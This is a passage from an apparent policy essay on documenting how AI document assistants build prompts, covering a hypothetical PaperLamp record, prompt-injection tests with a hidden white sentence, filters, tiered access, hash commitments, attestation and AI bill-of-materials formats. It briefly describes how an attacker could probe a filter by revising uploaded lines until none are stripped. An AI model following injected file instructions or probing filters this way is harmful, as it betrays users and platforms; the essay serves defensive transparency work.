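| Markers | A random delimiter around the file, new for each request, and a notice in the system prompt that the text inside is data |
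| Imitated special tokens | All message and tool markers in files become ordinary tokens. |
| Filters | One before the model and one after. Integrators can ask what each one scans. |
| Overrides | PaperLamp's instructions take priority over the customer's administrator, and the administrator's over the user. Files have no authority. |
| Version and dates | Version 4.2, changed 14 September 2026, last checked 1 October 2026. Change from 4.1: files moved from the user's message to a tool result. Model unchanged. |

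Suppose a tester uploads the forty-page company report with the white sentence on page 30, and PaperLamp ignores the sentence. The record shows that the platform sends all forty pages and keeps hidden text, so the sentence should have been in the extracted text. The attack may have failed because of the model, the role, the delimiter or the filters.

The record also helps with repeat tests. An evaluator who measured an attack success rate of 9% in August and 3% in October could see from the record that the platform had moved the file to a tool result in between. That move would be a likely cause of the drop, but the evaluator would still need to compare the two arrangements to be sure, since a filter's rules may also have changed.

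A reviewer can criticise the design without attacking the system. For example, they could point out that PaperLamp has both the text and an image of page 30, so it could compare them to find text that readers can't see. But the record doesn't show whether the model treats the delimiter as a boundary.

### A description or an inspection interface

Lian's phrase "expose or document" could mean two things. A platform could publish a static description of its assembly procedure (*A* in the notation used earlier), similar to PaperLamp's record, or it could offer an interface that returns the rendered prompt the procedure produces for a particular request (*R*).

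A description covers cases that a tester might never trigger, such as what happens to a 151-page file. It also takes little effort to publish and can leave out the wording of the system prompt. However, someone has to write it, and it may be wrong or out of date.

An interface shows what the platform sent, including pieces that the documentation's author forgot. If it also returned token numbers, an integrator could check whether a marker in a file had become a reserved token. But each query shows only one of the many prompts that a platform with optional blocks of text could build. The rendered prompt also omits information that the platform discarded earlier, such as the white colour of a sentence.

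Among the products compared earlier, Cloudflare's logs for AI Search come closest to such an interface. Cloudflare risks less by disclosing its prompt than most platforms would, because customers can replace its default prompt with their own. OpenAI or Google would reveal a long prompt of its own with every query.

A platform could limit this by returning a redacted version. PaperLamp's interface might replace its own instructions with a placeholder and show the rest in full, including the roles, the markers and the file's token numbers. It could show the random delimiter once the answer was complete, because the next request would have a new one. Each customer would see only its own requests, since rendered prompts often contain private documents.

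Redaction leaves some security problems unsolved. If a filter deletes suspicious lines before the model receives the file, an attacker could upload a file, see which lines were missing and revise them until the filter kept them all. The platform would have to hide the filter's effect, or limit the interface to identified customers and cap their queries. A platform starting from nothing should therefore publish the description first, because that takes less work and covers the basic question of where the file goes.

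### Levels of access

One document cannot serve everyone who could use this information. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* that the same is true of AI companies' reports in general, because investors, governments and researchers make different decisions. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which has drafted its own disclosure recommendations, and Allison-Hope consults for it.

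tairc proposes something similar for the results of security tests. Testers would publish a report on their methods and findings and keep exact attacks, full transcripts and confidential prompts in a restricted record. The affected company might get a third record with what it needs to reproduce and fix the flaw. The same idea could apply to prompt composition:

| Audience | What they would get |
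|---|---|
| Everyone | The assembly procedure, as in PaperLamp's record |
| Integrators under contract | What each filter scans, redacted rendered prompts for their own requests, and advance notice of changes |
| Vetted evaluators | The wording of the system prompt, the filters' rules, and a way to turn the filters off |
| Nobody outside the platform | Access keys, the delimiters of live requests and other customers' data |

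This arrangement answers most of the security objection, because the details most useful to attackers stay with a small group or inside the company. The weak point is the integrators. Anyone can open an API account in minutes, so "under contract" would have to mean more than accepting terms of service. Even then, if each of 1,000 integrators had an independent 0.5% chance of leaking the information in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be over 99%. A platform should therefore tell integrators only what it could tolerate attackers learning. If its filter skips tool results, it would be better to fix the filter than to rely on 1,000 companies to keep the gap secret.

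The commercial objection is harder to answer for a small company whose main asset is its prompt than for a large platform. Only evaluators would see the wording, and a confidentiality agreement would help the company show that it took reasonable measures to protect a trade secret. But an evaluator might also advise a competitor, so the rules would have to exclude anyone with such a conflict. A small company could also let evaluators read the prompt on the company's computers without taking a copy.

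tairc acknowledges that restricted access creates a different danger, since a company could use a confidential annex to hide bad results. It would therefore require a public report of any serious failure, naming the affected version, the kind of failure and whether the company has fixed it. Without such a rule, vetted evaluators might know about a failure but be unable to warn anyone.

Someone would also have to decide who counts as a vetted evaluator. Platforms could do this most easily, but they could turn away their critics. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute have the expertise and already test some models before release, though they are unlikely to have time for every document assistant and shop chatbot.

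A third possibility is to copy the Common Criteria, an international scheme under which national agencies license private laboratories to evaluate security products. The vendor usually pays the laboratory, which gives the laboratory a reason to please the vendor, but the agency can withdraw the laboratory's licence. Several of the agencies in the G7 group already take part. University researchers would probably need a cheaper route, such as an independent panel that approves individual projects and requires platforms to explain refusals.

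### Checking whether a record is true

A platform could publish an inaccurate record by mistake or on purpose. Outsiders have three ways to check parts of it.

The simplest way to check a platform's record is with a harmless file whose correct handling follows from that record. A tester could make a PDF that contains the word "maple" in black text, "cedar" in white text and "birch" in a picture, then ask the assistant to list every tree named in the file. If PaperLamp's record is right, the model has access to all three words. If the assistant never mentions "cedar", the platform may be dropping hidden text after all. To check for truncation, the tester could put a different word on each page of a long file and ask for the words on particular pages.

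Moonshot AI's published tests for companies that host Kimi are similar, because Moonshot supplies the expected results. Wang and colleagues use another version of the method for models with public templates, comparing token counts with the official chat templates.

Repeated tests can also show whether the platform treats some requests differently. If it handled 5% of requests differently and a test reliably detected the difference, 60 independent uploads would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one such request. But the model may leave out a word by mistake or name a tree it has only guessed. A dishonest platform could also recognise well-known test files and treat them differently. Test files are poor at identifying roles, because a model's answer seldom shows whether the file came in a user message or a tool result.

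**Hashes.** A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a text. Nobody can feasibly find a different text with the same hash. A platform can publish the hash of a secret prompt and later show the prompt to an evaluator, who computes its hash and checks that it matches the published one.

A bare hash would help someone who already had a good guess. A rival with a leaked copy of the prompt could compute the hash of each likely edit until one matched. To prevent this, the platform adds a long random value, *r*, to the prompt, *s*, and publishes only the commitment:

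c = H(r, s)

The platform keeps *r* secret until it reveals the prompt. A platform that builds prompts from ten optional blocks could publish ten commitments, one per block, instead of one for each of the 1,024 possible prompts.

Suppose xAI had published a commitment with each prompt edit in July 2025, without publishing the prompts. An investigator could later have confirmed that the prompt xAI handed over for 9 July matched that day's commitment, but not that Grok was using it. xAI could also have published several commitments and later revealed whichever prompt looked best. A single public log that the platform cannot rewrite, with one numbered entry for each product and date, would make this much harder.

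Existing rules use hashes for other parts of a system. ETSI requires developers to release hashes for the model components they share, and the G7 group recommends them for models and datasets. The group also wants authors to digitally sign their inventories. A signature proves who signed a record and that nobody has altered it since, but the record can still be false.

A disclosure standard could include attestation by secure hardware. Some processors can compute a hash of the software they load and sign it with a key built into the chip. An outsider who has the approved software can compute its hash and compare the two. If the hashes match, the outsider has evidence that the server runs the approved program, including the code that assembles prompts.

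Apple devices send some AI requests to servers called Private Cloud Compute. A device sends a request only to a server that can prove it is running software listed in a public log. A document assistant could use the same approach to show which code added an uploaded document to the prompt.

This is the strongest of the three methods and by far the most expensive. It proves only which program ran, so someone still has to read the program to learn what it does with a file. If the program fetches the system prompt from elsewhere after starting, the hash may not cover the prompt. A filter on another server would need its own attestation. The method also relies on the chip maker and the data centre's physical security, and researchers with access to the hardware have extracted signing keys from some chips. For most document assistants, test files and a log of commitments would be a more proportionate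 start.

### Software inventories and system cards as carriers

Companies would adopt a new record faster if it fit a format they already use. The most obvious candidate is the software bill of materials (SBOM), an inventory of the components in a piece of software. When someone discovers a flaw in a component, security teams use the SBOM to find out whether they are affected.

The G7 group's list extends the idea to AI. Its seven groups of elements cover the inventory itself, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. It has no element for system prompts. A company could put some of its assembly procedure under "system data flow", which describes how information moves between components, or under input and output properties, whose examples include the type of tokenizer. The security controls element includes filters and "prompt injection controls",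 but a company could fill it in without saying where its filters run.

The list is voluntary and describes data that could be useful without requiring any of it. For that reason, Allan Friedman, who worked on SBOMs in several US government roles, says "These aren't the minimum elements", according to CyberScoop. Another critic told the publication that the list does not deal adequately with what happens at runtime, which matters here because a platform composes a new prompt for each request. ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from France's cybersecurity agency, says the list is likely to change as AI develops, so an element for prompts could still be added.

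Two technical formats could carry the details. One is CycloneDX, a standard published by Ecma International as *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2nd edition, 2025). Its official names for extra properties partly cover prompts. The *cdx:ai-ml Namespace Taxonomy* lets a company mark a component as a prompt template or a chat template and include the text of a chat template. It also reserves a category for properties about prompts, but lists none.

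OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* recommends using extra properties or links for any information that lacks a dedicated field in version 1.7. PaperLamp could add a property today for the role of uploaded files, but another company might give the same property a different name, in which case software could not compare the two.

Even the official names are used inconsistently. The taxonomy allows only "true" or "false" for the property that marks a chat template, but the guide's example gives the name of a template, so a program that followed the taxonomy strictly would reject that example.

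CycloneDX can also describe a workflow as a series of tasks with steps, inputs and outputs. The guide uses this to describe model training and mentions testing as another use. The assembly procedure is a series of steps, from converting the file to adding the markers, so a workflow description may suit it better than a list of properties.

The other format, SPDX, has a free-text field, *informationAboutApplication*, for how an application uses a model. SPDX suggests including the steps that prepare the input and any outside services. A platform could put its entire record there for people to read, but programs could not reliably extract a file's role from prose. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025), a paper on how the SPDX specification for AI came about, suggests a way to develop structured fields. It reports that the developers checked the specification against regulations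 and six industry uses, interviewed practitioners and tried it in one company case study.

Some tools already list prompts. *The AI Bill of Materials Report*, documentation from the software company Mend, describes one that searches a company's code for models, prompts, tools and agent settings and exports the results in CycloneDX or SPDX format. An integrator could use this tool to list the prompts it wrote, but the tool could not find text that the model company adds on its own servers.

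System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, would be a poor place for the record itself because they describe a model at its release, and a platform may change its prompts several times before the next release. They are a better place for test results, provided that each result is labeled with the version of the record it applies to.

Platforms would need a reason to use even a suitable format. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) argues that norms, contracts, procurement rules and regulation can create demand for AI inventories, and that suppliers need better tools and agreement on the inventories' contents. Large customers could start before regulators act. For example, a hospital group buying a document assistant could ask in its contract for the ten fields and notice of any change.

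### How a standard could fail

The most likely failure is that the record goes out of date. Allison-Hope and Wallace want companies to report on a regular, predictable schedule, which suits annual reports but not prompts that change three times in a week. A platform could avoid most of the delay by generating the record from the same configuration files that run the product. The record would also need to show when it was last checked, because an old date of last change could mean either that nothing has changed since or that nobody has looked.

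A standard could also produce disclosures that nobody tests. A purchasing department might count completed fields and prefer a product with markers to one without. Yet in Kaya's experiment, tags around a planted comment coincided with more successful attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A buyer needs test results for the version on offer, including the number of attempts and whether the attacker could adapt. The G7 group similarly warns that its own list will not improve security unless companies connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners.

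A fixed format could also discourage better designs. The ten fields suit platforms that join instructions and documents into one prompt and then try to mark which is which. CaMeL, the defence that tracks where information comes from, uses rules outside the prompt to block unsafe actions. A platform that used it might have little to enter under markers or filters, and could look worse than a competitor that had a weaker design but filled in every field. The standard could allow "not applicable" with an explanation and add a field for protections outside the prompt. The fields would also have to be revised as designs changed, and each revision would make old and new records harder to compare.
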